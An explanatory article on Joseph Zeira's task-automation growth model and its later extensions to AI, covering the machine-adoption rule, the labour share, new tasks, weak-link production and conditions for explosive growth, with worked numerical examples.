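# Zeira's task-automation model and its use in reasoning about AI and economic growth

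## Zeira's 1998 model: machines replace workers when wages are high enough

The task-automation model is a theory of economic growth in which machines take over people's work one task at a time. Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1998. In the model, producers hire people to do a task until someone invents a machine that can do it. They then buy the machine only if it costs no more than the people would. Economists now use models based on Zeira's to reason about artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start from his model and treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has been under way for at least 200 years.

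Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why output per person differs so much between countries and why the differences last; he was not writing about AI. In his model, innovations reduce the labour a producer needs but raise the capital, so whether adopting them is worthwhile depends on the country's wages. Macroeconomists usually represent technology as a number that multiplies output, whatever mix of inputs a country uses. This makes a better technology better everywhere, so it is hard to explain why any country would turn it down.

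### Tasks, shares and substitution

A task is a step in producing output, such as sewing a seam or checking an invoice. Either labour or capital can perform each task. Zeira called these steps intermediate goods. Automation means switching a task from labour to capital. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest is the labour share.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to the others, producers use about 2% less of it relative to the others when the elasticity is 2, and about 0.5% less when it is 0.5. When the elasticity is exactly 1, a case economists call Cobb–Douglas production, the change in quantity cancels the change in price, so each task keeps a fixed share of spending whatever its price. When the elasticity is below 1, a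 shortage of any one task caps total output, no matter how much a producer has of everything else. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function.

Zeira's 2006 model is Cobb–Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one, while his later work with Hideki Nakamura requires an elasticity above one. In the published version of *Automation and unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2024) cite two studies that estimate the elasticity between tasks within industries at about 0.9, and argue that it should be higher for a whole economy. Much of the later disagreement about AI and growth depends on the value of this elasticity.

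### The adoption rule

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) builds a newer model on the 1998 idea and gives the simplest statement of the mechanism. Firms combine many intermediate goods, numbered j, into one final good. One worker can make one unit of any intermediate good in a period. If a machine for good j exists, it also makes one unit, and it costs k(j) units of capital. Machines for higher-numbered goods cost more because, as Nakamura and Zeira explain in a column on the paper, people invent the easy machines first and the complicated ones later.

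A firm that uses a unit of capital pays R for it each period, which covers interest and wear. The machine for good j therefore costs R·k(j) per period, and the worker costs the wage w. The firm uses the machine only if

R·k(j) ≤ w.

This is the adoption rule. An invention can exist, work perfectly well and stay on the shelf, because people are cheaper.

Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2015), in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, number the tasks from 0 to 1 and assume that the machine for task i costs 1/(1 − i) units of capital, so machines for the last few tasks are very expensive. Under the rule, firms then automate a fraction 1 − R/w of the tasks. They automate none if the wage equals R, half if it is twice R, and nine-tenths if it is ten times R.

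### Why automation raises the wage

In these models, wages affect automation and automation also affects wages. Machines make some tasks cheap and plentiful, and workers who do the remaining tasks become more productive because they work alongside more capital. Alesina and colleagues give the example of an accountant who used to do calculations by hand and now leaves them to a computer.

*Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006) gives a Cobb–Douglas version of the model that makes the effect easy to compute. Competition pushes the price of each task down to its cost, which is the machine's cost if a machine does it and, in the simplest case, the wage if a person does. The final good has a price of 1, so firms break even only when the average of the logarithms of all the task costs equals log a, where a is the country's general productivity, which depends on its geography, infrastructure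 and so on. If a machine makes one task cheaper, firms earn a profit at the old wage, so they expand and compete for workers until the wage rises enough to eliminate the profit.

In an invented numerical example, not one of Zeira's, three tasks have equal weight. A machine for the first task costs 2 per unit of the task, and a machine for the second costs 3.5. Nobody has invented a machine for the third. Each machine costs the same in every country because capital moves freely across borders.

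In a country whose productivity gives it a wage of 3 when people do everything, the first machine, at 2, is cheaper than a worker, so firms adopt it. The three task costs must still multiply to 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so 2 × w × w = 27 and the wage rises to 3.67. The second machine, at 3.5, is now cheaper than a worker too, so firms also adopt it. Then 2 × 3.5 × w = 27, and the wage rises to 3.86. The process stops there because there is no third machine.

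A second country starts with a wage of 1.5. The first machine costs more than a worker there, so firms don't adopt it, the wage stays at 1.5, and firms never have reason to consider the second machine. In a third country, which starts at 2.9, firms adopt the first machine and the wage rises to 3.49. That is just below the cost of the second machine, so they don't adopt the second.

| Wage without machines | Machines adopted | Final wage | Labour share | Output per worker |
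|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 1.50 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2.9 | first | 3.49 | 67% | 5.2 |
| 3.0 | both | 3.86 | 33% | 11.6 |

In the first and last rows, the initial productivity gap is 2 to 1. After adoption, the gap is about 2.6 in wages and about 7.7 in output per worker. Output is measured before subtracting payments for capital, and two-thirds of the richer country's output goes to the owners of the machines. If those owners live abroad, the incomes of people in the two countries differ only by the wage gap. In the middle row, a country 3% less productive than the leader ends up with less than half the leader's output per worker. The jump is so abrupt partly because the example has only three tasks. With many tasks, firms would adopt machines in smaller steps, but the initial difference would still be amplified.

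The two main results of Zeira's 1998 paper are that only countries with high productivity adopt labour-saving, capital-using innovations, and that adopting them greatly widens the existing productivity differences between countries. In the working-paper version, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (1995), Zeira traced large, persistent differences in both output and growth rates to small differences in underlying parameters. When Nakamura and Zeira restated the 1998 results two decades later, they left out the comparison between countries and emphasized that adoption requires high wages and that automation raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. This later summary is the one that matters for AI, because it applies to a single economy over time.

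### Older versions of the idea, and some evidence

The idea that expensive labour encourages mechanisation is much older than Zeira's model. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) traces it to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the 19th century because American labour was scarce. At about the same time, the economist David Champernowne built what Nakamura and Zeira regard as the first task-based model. He wanted to give a foundation to the aggregate production function, the formula that relates an economy's total output to its total capital and labour. Zeira's contribution was to put such a model inside a full account of growth, in which wages, prices and the adoption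 of machines all determine one another.

The historical cases fit the rule fairly well. Acemoglu cites Robert Allen's work on the spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine, which cut labour costs in cotton. These machines spread quickly in 18th-century Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where they saved less money. Mark Elvin gives a similar explanation for China, where people had a sophisticated spinning wheel for hemp in the 14th century but later abandoned it and never adapted it for cotton, largely because labour was cheap.

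Alesina and colleagues tested the rule on modern data. They reasoned that strict labour regulation raises the pay of low-skilled workers relative to high-skilled ones, so it should push firms towards machines in low-skilled sectors and away from them in high-skilled sectors. Using measures such as employment protection, union coverage and the minimum wage, they found the expected pattern in capital, patents and estimated productivity. These results support the rule, but they come from comparing rich countries that differ in many ways besides their labour laws, so other differences could explain part of the pattern.

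Acemoglu shows that Habakkuk's claim holds only under certain conditions. Scarce labour makes machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and lowers the profits of the firms that would buy it. He proves that scarcity encourages technology if the technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the output that one more worker adds) and discourages it if the technology raises that product. In most growth models, technology raises the marginal product by assumption, but it can lower it in the class of models that includes Champernowne's and Zeira's.

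That seems to conflict with the claim that automation raises wages, in large part because the two economists hold different things fixed. Acemoglu's basic analysis keeps the supply of capital constant, so firms that equip one more task must take capital away from others. In the three-task example, capital comes from abroad at a constant price, and the worker in the last task gains from it. Acemoglu also points out that past machines may have raised wages over the long run even if the next one lowers the marginal product of labour when it is adopted. Zeira's feedback therefore depends on whether capital keeps accumulating. A country that could not save or borrow to pay for the machines would not get the same rise in wages.

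### Machines as engines of growth

The 1998 paper took inventions as given and compared countries. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth*, first circulated in 2005, examines the growth of the world economy since the industrial revolution. In the basic version of its model, invention costs nothing, and a machine appears as soon as there is demand for it. Growth depends on whether wages keep rising enough to create that demand.

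Zeira assumes that machine costs rise without limit towards the end of the line, where he places jobs such as the engineer's and the chief executive's. But they rise slowly enough that a suitable average of them, b, is finite, so the return on capital never falls below a/b. New capital goes into new tasks, whereas in a standard growth model it is added to the same activities and its return falls until saving is no longer worthwhile. If ρ measures how impatient households are, growth continues for ever when a is greater than b(1 + ρ), at a rate that approaches a/(b(1 + ρ)) − 1 per period. Otherwise growth eventually stops, and a country with very low productivity never industrialises.

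Producers adopt machines only when wages are high enough, so anything that holds wages down is bad for growth. Suppose producers have monopoly power and keep a share z of their revenue as profit. Effective productivity then falls from a to a(1 − z). An economy 10% above the threshold would grow by 10% a period under competition, but a profit share of one-tenth would end that growth.

Zeira used these results to propose two triggers for the industrial revolution, the discovery of America, which raised productivity and hence the cost of labour in Western Europe, and the collapse of feudalism and its monopoly rights. He cites estimates that income per person rose by about 60% between 1500 and 1820 in Western Europe, its overseas offshoots and Japan taken together, and by 7% in the rest of the world. The timing fits his hypotheses, but the same figures would fit many other explanations, and Zeira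 called both hypotheses very preliminary.

### Two results that do not fit the facts

Nakamura and Zeira name two shortcomings of the 1998 model. The first is that total factor productivity doesn't grow in the model, while studies of actual economies find that it does. Growth in total factor productivity, also called the Solow residual, is the part of output growth that neither more capital nor more labour explains. The model's adoption rule suggests why it is zero. If firms adopt each machine when it costs exactly as much as the worker it replaces, the swap saves them nothing. Output per worker then rises only because firms keep adding capital, and growth accounting attributes the whole increase to that capital.

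The second is that the labour share falls to zero in the long run. In the three-task example, each machine moved a third of national income from workers to owners of capital, although the wage rose both times. Aghion and colleagues reduce the model to a formula with the same property, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is general productivity. The exponent α is the capital share, and it reflects the share and importance of the tasks that firms have automated. As automation approaches completion, α approaches one and labour's share approaches zero. Nakamura and Zeira note that labour's share actually stayed near two-thirds for most of the time economists have measured it, and is still around 60% after its recent decline.

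Zeira had already tried a remedy in *Machines as Engines of Growth* by adding a second sector, services such as education and the arts, in which machines cannot help. If such services make up two-thirds of consumption, the labour share settles at a realistic 0.6 under his assumptions. The remedy requires assuming that part of the economy cannot be automated, which is an awkward assumption when applied to AI systems that can tutor and write. Later economists have preferred to assume either that new tasks for people keep appearing or that every task is essential.

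## Two repairs: inventing new tasks, or making every task essential

Both repairs start from the formula to which Aghion and colleagues reduced Zeira's model, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), in which the capital share α rises with automation. If general productivity A grows at a rate g and people invest a constant share of their income, output per person eventually grows at the rate

g/(1 − α).

Growth exceeds g because capital accumulates. A 1% rise in A raises output by 1%, so people invest 1% more and the capital stock eventually rises by 1%. The extra capital raises output by a further α%, which leads to more investment, and so on. The series 1 + α + α² + … adds up to 1/(1 − α). If g is 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when α is one-third, by 2% when it is one-half and by 10% when it is 0.9.

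In this version, the economist chooses α, and no firm compares the cost of a machine with a wage. Aghion and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that firms use capital for every task that capital can do. In another footnote, they note that automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. This condition is equivalent to the adoption rule, because one unit of capital does the same work as one worker in their model, and capital is cheaper than labour exactly when there is more of it per task. Assuming that the condition holds removes Zeira's question of whether wages are high enough for firms to automate.

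### What the formula gets wrong

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so α should have risen and growth should have sped up. But the regularities of economic growth that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961, now called Kaldor's facts, include roughly constant growth rates and a roughly constant capital share. Aghion and colleagues consider them a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira write that American growth per person has averaged 1.8% a year since at least 1870 and was fairly steady for most of that time. Under the formula, a rise in the capital share from one-third to one-half would have lifted that rate to 2.4%, enough to make Americans about 80% richer after a century than they would have been at 1.8%.

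A model for forecasting the effects of AI therefore has to explain why earlier automation did not have the effects that the formula predicts.

### New tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed in 2016 that inventors create new tasks for people while automating old ones. In their terms, the displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines, and the reinstatement effect is the arrival of new tasks in which people have the advantage. If the two effects keep pace, the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant even though automation continues.

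In their model the tasks in use always form a range of length one, from N − 1 to N. Capital can do the tasks up to a point I, and only labour can do those above it. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and capital does the first 0.4. Inventors then automate another 0.1, which leaves people with half the tasks. If inventors also create new tasks from 1 to 1.1, the oldest tasks, from 0 to 0.1, drop out of use. Capital now does the tasks from 0.1 to 0.5, and people again do 60% of the tasks. Output has still grown, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are more productive at newer tasks.

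In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the two kinds of invention keep pace because inventors earn more from technologies that use whichever input is cheap. If automation runs ahead, labour becomes cheaper, which makes automating the next task less profitable and inventing a task for people more profitable. *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, a survey that sets out this model and the rival one by Aghion and colleagues, describes how the economy returns to its old labour share after such a disturbance. Wages thus regain some of the role they had in Zeira's model, but here they affect what people invent as well as what firms adopt.

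The result holds only for some parameter values, and the constant capital share depends entirely on a steady supply of new tasks that need people. History gives some reason to expect that supply, since jobs such as computer repair did not exist in 1900. But history is a weaker guide to AI than to earlier machines, because an AI system might learn a new task about as soon as people do, which a loom could not. Reinstatement would then fail even if inventors created as many tasks as before.

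Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks and keep the adoption rule. In their model the number of tasks, T, grows, no old tasks disappear, and machines exist for the first M tasks. They require the wage to stay high enough for firms to adopt every machine as it appears. Machines for later tasks cost more, so the wage must keep rising. For it to do so without labour's share vanishing, the number of tasks left to people must grow faster than the number automated. New tasks therefore determine long-run growth, while automation determines how income is divided between capital and labour.

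In their balanced-growth example, σ is 2 and the cost of a machine rises roughly with the square of its task's place in the line. If M grows by 1% a year, the cost of the newest machine rises by about 2% a year, and so must the wage. T and output per worker then grow by 2% a year. Each year's automation affects a smaller fraction of the jobs people do, so the unemployment it causes falls towards zero. Measured total factor productivity also grows, which removes the other defect of the 1998 model. Nakamura and Zeira kept the unemployment result in the version they published in 2024.

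Nakamura and Zeira assume, however, that labour's share never falls to zero. They conclude from this that the cost of machines cannot fall too far, because labour's share would then disappear. This is consistent within the model, but it gives little reassurance about AI, because a large fall in the cost of machines is what people worry about. The two economists themselves advise some caution about such a strong result.

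### Essential tasks and Baumol's cost disease

Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine by setting σ below one, which makes every task essential. This lets them use the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly often end up with a smaller share of the economy, while slow-improving industries take a larger one. Farming has become far more productive, but people didn't increase how much they eat to match, so food's share of spending fell. A haircut takes about as long as it ever did, but its price has to rise with wages elsewhere because barbers would otherwise take other jobs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

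In the model, automated tasks play the part of farming and the remaining human tasks the part of haircuts. Firms spread capital K evenly over the fraction β of tasks that are automated, and labour L evenly over the rest. Output is then

Y = A·[β^(1/σ)·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1/2 this becomes much simpler:

Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L].

More capital shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The second depends on how many tasks people still do and sets a limit that more capital cannot overcome. The capital share is the first term divided by the sum of the two. The table shows what happens if firms automate 90% of tasks and then only add capital.

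| Capital per worker | Output per worker, as a multiple of A | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 89% |
| 100 | 55 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 7% |
| unlimited | 100 | 0% |

The owners of capital have a hundred times as much capital in the third row as in the first, but their share of income is less than a tenth as large. The automated tasks have become so cheap that most spending goes to the 10% of tasks that people do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

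With unlimited capital, output per worker is A/(1−β)², which is 100 times A at 90% automation and 10,000 times A at 99%. Halving the number of human tasks quadruples this limit. The limit also depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.9 and 90% automation, it is ten billion times A, too high to matter in practice. Tasks can therefore be essential in principle without holding growth back much.

### How nearly everything can be automated while labour keeps its share

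Automating more tasks concentrates workers on the tasks that remain, so each of those gets more labour. It also spreads capital over more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. At σ = 1/2, raising the fraction automated from 50% to 90% has the same effect on output as multiplying the number of workers by 25 and cutting the capital stock by about 70%. Aghion and colleagues found this surprising, because one might expect automation to work like an increase in capital, as it does when σ is above one.

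The capital share therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. More capital makes automated tasks cheaper and lowers their share of spending, while further automation raises it. In the table, capital's share falls from 45% to 7% as capital per worker rises from 100 to 1,000. It would have stayed at 45% if firms had also automated two-thirds of the remaining tasks, bringing the share of tasks automated to 96.6%.

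Aghion and colleagues looked for a path on which the two forces balance. They assumed firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so β approaches one but never reaches it. Effective labour then grows at a constant rate, as in a standard growth model. In their simulation the rate is 2% a year. The capital share starts at zero, when people do everything, and levels off near one-third, so workers still receive about two-thirds of income when machines do almost every task.

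An example with invented numbers shows why the capital share settles. If σ = 1/2 and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, long-run growth is 2%. Half of all tasks are automated after about 70 years and nine-tenths after about 230. If A is fixed at 1, the long-run capital share is the sum of the growth and depreciation rates divided by the share of output invested. With 5% depreciation and 21% investment, it is 7/21, or one-third.

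This balance breaks down if automation is too fast relative to saving, even if every task is essential. Restrepo showed Aghion and colleagues that the capital share can then rise to one, and labour's share fall to zero. With the same investment and depreciation, this happens if firms automate more than about 8% of the remaining tasks each year, because people do not save enough to equip all the automated tasks with capital.

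### Better machines

Another weakness of the balanced path is that A must stay constant. Automation is then the only technical progress, so a tractor never improves after it replaces the horse. When Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2% a year and chose the pace of automation that kept the capital share constant, growth accelerated throughout the 150 years of automation they simulated. Kaldor's facts require both the growth rate and the capital share to be steady, but they could not generally hold both steady when A grew.

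They also tried alternating 30-year periods with and without automation, while A grew by 0.4% a year. This could produce a high capital share and slow growth, which at least superficially resembled recent American experience. But they acknowledged that other parameter values gave a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model.

In 2024, Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the original AI model, published a different solution with Xiaojie Liu. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, summarise it as a balance between automation, which raises the capital share, and better machines, which lower it. When σ is below one, a machine that works twice as well has the same effect on the capital share as twice as many machines. The two kinds of progress can therefore offset each other while people still do many tasks, and growth can be steady without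 β approaching one. Aghion and colleagues had noticed this possibility, but in their version the two rates had to match exactly, which they thought unlikely. Jones and Liu then built a model in which automation itself results from innovation.

Their own estimates fit this account imperfectly. For American manufacturing, they found that the average productivity of capital at its tasks had grown little since 1960, although the account relies on machines getting better. They inferred this from industry data by assuming that automation and better capital were the only sources of productivity growth, and that labour's productivity at each task was constant. If people also became better at their tasks, the estimates would be wrong.

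### Why the two repairs are hard to combine

The two repairs require incompatible values of σ, even though the economy has plainly gained new tasks and some tasks are plainly essential. Nakamura and Zeira show that firms will adopt every new task only if σ is above one, but tasks are weak links only if σ is below one.

For example, suppose people do all the work and divide their time equally among ten equally important tasks. Adding an eleventh leaves less time for each of the others. At σ = 2, the gain from variety outweighs the lost time, and output rises by 10%. At σ = 1/2, output falls by about 17% because the economy now has another essential task, so a firm that could choose would leave the new task out.

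Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by having each new task replace an old one. The number of tasks never changes, so a new task doesn't spread labour more thinly, and it raises output because people are better at it than at the task it replaces. Their model can therefore work with σ above or below one. Nakamura and Zeira object that when σ is above one, firms would profit from keeping the old tasks as well. They also doubt that tasks disappear, since people still grow wheat, olives and figs and go to the theatre, as they did in ancient times.

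The objection about profit no longer applies when σ is below one, but then firms would want to drop even more tasks than the model allows. Either way, firms would not choose the fixed number of tasks that the model assumes. Whether tasks disappear also depends partly on how we define them. For example, ploughing with oxen has almost vanished from rich countries, but farmers there still prepare soil for crops.

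Jones and Tonetti build their model on the broader definition. Every task is something people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and inventors add new procedures for doing it. Farmers once tilled by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Firms use whichever procedure costs least, which brings Zeira's adoption rule back into a model with weak links. A new procedure can only help, since a firm can ignore it if it costs more. Mathematically, it has the same effect as making capital or labour more productive at an existing task.

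This choice keeps σ below one without making invention harmful, but it doesn't fit all work well. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing a computer or entering data into a spreadsheet, did not always exist. They also explored a version with two layers, in which people value variety among goods and each good requires its own essential tasks. Inventors could then add a new good, with new tasks, without making the old goods harder to produce. Substitution could be easy between goods but difficult between the tasks behind each one. For example, a diner could go to the cinema instead of a restaurant, but the restaurant could not replace its cook with more tables. Jones and Tonetti found that the extra layer made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions the same, so they kept the simpler one.

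## When the model predicts explosive growth

When every task is essential and people still do some of them, automation can continue for centuries while growth stays steady. Once machines can do all the work, growth can accelerate without limit. Under Cobb–Douglas production, even partial automation can be enough to cause this.

"Explosive growth" has more than one meaning. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output, a rate that doubles the economy every 2.6 years. Aghion and colleagues give two mathematical definitions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result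 means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

### Automating every task

Suppose machines do every task in the production of goods. Labour drops out of the formula, which becomes Y = AK. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in September 2025, interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output, capital wears out at a rate δ and A grows at a rate g, then output grows at the rate

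g + sA − δ.

The growth rate rises with A, so continuing technical progress produces a Type I explosion, though it may take a long time. With invented values of 20% for investment, 5% for depreciation and 2% for the growth of A, and with A starting at 0.5, annual growth is 7% at first, 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70.

Automating research can have a stronger effect. In Aghion and colleagues' example, people still make all the goods, but capital, K, does all the research and produces K·A^φ new ideas a year. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge, A, affects the search for more: it is positive if past discoveries help research and negative if the easy discoveries run out. Better ideas raise output, some of that output is invested in more capital, and the added capital produces more ideas. Even if capital grew only as fast as A, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^φ,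 so it would rise with A whenever φ is above zero.

For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 1/2, the rate doubles to 4% after 50 years, to 8% after another 25 and to 16% after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output becomes infinite in year 100.

Whether real research behaves like this depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A useful measure is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. If capital does all the research but people are still essential in production, an explosion requires this figure to be above one. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about one-third for the whole economy. If that estimate is right, automating research alone would not even sustain constant growth unless the population grew.

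It could still cause a temporary burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips has been doubling about every ten months.

Other estimates are more favourable to an explosion. The figure rises to about three-fifths if laboratories can copy their best researchers instead of hiring less able ones. It is above one for software and about five for semiconductors, although these two estimates leave out help from discoveries in other fields. AI research could therefore accelerate itself even if research in general could not, at least until it needed something computers cannot supply, such as data from the wider economy.

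### When partial automation is enough

Aghion and colleagues also found a Type II explosion in which people still do some of the work in both production and research. Output is Y = A^a·K^α·L^(1−α), and research produces K^b·S^λ·A^φ new ideas a year, where S is the number of researchers. They interpret α as the fraction of tasks automated in goods production and b as the fraction automated in research. The exponent a measures how strongly ideas raise output.

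Through the multiplier 1/(1 − α), a 1% increase in ideas eventually raises the capital stock by a/(1 − α)%. The additional capital raises the flow of new ideas by b times that percentage, and the larger stock of ideas raises it by a further φ%. If these two effects add up to more than 1%, the flow of ideas grows faster than the stock, and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

a·b / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1.

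If α, b and φ are all 1/2, growth explodes whenever a is above 1/2, even though people still do half of the tasks. The last step of the published chapter's proof was wrong, but the result is correct. Philip Trammell found the error and proved the result another way. Charles Jones's corrected copy also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

How much automation explosive growth requires depends on the estimate of research productivity. Suppose machines do all the research and a is 1. If 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by one-third of a percent, firms must automate more than two-thirds of goods tasks. If it improves technology by three-fifths of a percent, the threshold falls to two-fifths. Capital already receives about two-fifths of national income, so on the higher estimate the economy would reach the threshold as soon as machines took over research.

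This conclusion depends on Cobb–Douglas production. The condition treats the exponents α and b as constants, but when σ is below one, they in effect fall towards zero as capital accumulates, and the left side of the condition falls with them. Automating a fixed fraction of tasks therefore doesn't produce explosive growth unless that fraction is 100%.

Continuing automation can still raise growth, as it does in the production of goods. At σ = 1/2, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same long-run effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year. Growth is faster but steady, and it would accelerate indefinitely only if automation kept speeding up or reached every task.

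### Superintelligence and other limits

Many futurists expect an explosion in intelligence to come first and cause the explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues represent this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones and letting an AI system improve its own cognitive ability. If greater ability makes further improvement proportionally faster, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. Output may still rise only modestly, because physical tasks are essential. For output to explode, the system must also find ways to improve physical work without limit.

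Aghion and colleagues give several reasons why explosive growth might not occur. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may become scarce for an AI system just as they do for people, which would make φ zero or negative. The laws of physics may also limit progress at essential tasks. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants.

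Rapid innovation can also weaken the incentive to innovate, because each product earns profits for less time before a new one replaces it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) develops this argument in a model where firms choose how ambitious their research is. Under some conditions, automating more of the research leads firms to attempt more radical innovations up to a point, after which they return to incremental ones. This objection depends on what private firms will pay for, so it has less force where governments fund the research.

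### When full automation pays

The examples so far assume that firms use machines as soon as machines can do the work. Trammell and Korinek bring back the comparison with wages. In their model, people can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that do everything a worker can do. The robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ units of output. Firms start building robots once

K/L > (1/θ)·α/(1 − α).

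As equipment accumulates and technology improves, wages rise but the return on equipment stays the same. Eventually a robot yields more than equipment bought for the same money. This is Zeira's adoption rule, R·k ≤ w, applied to one machine that can do every task, with k equal to 1/θ. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build such machines at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

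"Eventually" may be a long time. Suppose a robot costs $5 million, so interest and wear come to $500,000 a year, and the worker it would replace earns $50,000 a year. If wages grow by 2% a year, the robot becomes worthwhile after about 116 years.

A fall in the cost of machines can bring that date much closer. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimate that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. If the whole cost of the robot fell that fast, it would pay for itself in just over three years. Motors and materials are unlikely to become cheaper nearly that quickly, so the calculation is more relevant to desk work than to plumbing.

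Once firms build robots, output is proportional to capital plus a contribution from labour, growth accelerates as A rises, and labour's share falls towards zero. In Zeira's model, more capital raises the wage because people work alongside it. This effect disappears when firms can turn capital into additional workers. General technical progress still raises wages, but cheaper robots lower them. If α is one-third, wages fall when robot productivity grows more than three times as fast as general productivity.

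Natural resources could slow the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did all the work in production, the multiplier 1/(1 − α) from capital accumulation would rise from 1.5 to 20. Technical progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year. That rate would be extraordinary, but it would be constant and below Davidson's threshold. If machines also did a substantial part of the research, growth would accelerate despite the resource constraint, though Trammell and Korinek accept that it could not accelerate forever.

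### A forecasting model driven by computing power

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a task model to simulate the transition to full automation. Tasks are essential in the model, with σ below one, and AI systems supply "digital workers" that can do more of them as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Let C be the effective compute behind the most capable AI system. It depends mainly on the largest training run, with an adjustment for extra computation while the system is working. Automation begins to rise from an initial fraction β₀ when C reaches a level C₀, and is complete at C₁. Between those levels, the fraction of labour tasks that AI can do is

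β = β₀ + (1 − β₀)·log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀).

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates the same number of additional tasks. If β₀ is 10% and C₁ is 10,000 times C₀, every tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. Users of the model choose the distance between C₀ and C₁, which is highly uncertain and largely determines how sudden the transition is.

Unlike Zeira's rule, this formula contains no wage, so two economies with the same AI systems could automate the same tasks even if one paid its workers ten times as much. Costs matter at the next step, when an imaginary planner allocates computing power to maximise people's welfare. Harder tasks need more computation for each digital worker, much as later tasks need more expensive machines in Zeira's model. The planner assigns a task to AI only if the benefits exceed the costs, without any firm comparing a machine with a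 market wage.

The simulations project world output, consumption, investment, the size of training runs and the fraction of tasks automated over time. Higher output funds more chips and more research on hardware and software, which increase the supply of digital workers. As automation nears completion, the economy increasingly resembles the Y = AK case.

Epoch's researchers acknowledge several omissions. Some probably make the simulated growth too slow. For example, total factor productivity is constant, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or materials. Others probably make it too fast. The model leaves out shortages of training data, and its planner counts all the benefits of research to society, whereas a private investor would count only some. Users can correct for this by reducing the returns to research. The model also has no new tasks for people, so it excludes the mechanism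 that Acemoglu and Restrepo used to explain why past automation did not eliminate labour's share.

### Explosion despite bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition for partial automation to an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one field can help another, as when better chips allow more experiments on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

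In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, yet growth reaches a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to get there.

Trammell and Korinek point out that growth has not yet accelerated, but also that an explosion beginning in research would give little warning. Ordinary growth today is therefore only weak evidence against a forecast of explosive growth, which makes the forecast hard to test in advance.

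Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that machines will eventually take over every bottleneck, but does not predict a singularity. He assumes that AI can do any work with a finite amount of computing power and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He defines a kind of work as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount or value of that work does too. This is broader than a weak link because it includes work that merely becomes more and more expensive. Other work is supplementary, and Restrepo suggests the arts and hospitality as possible examples.

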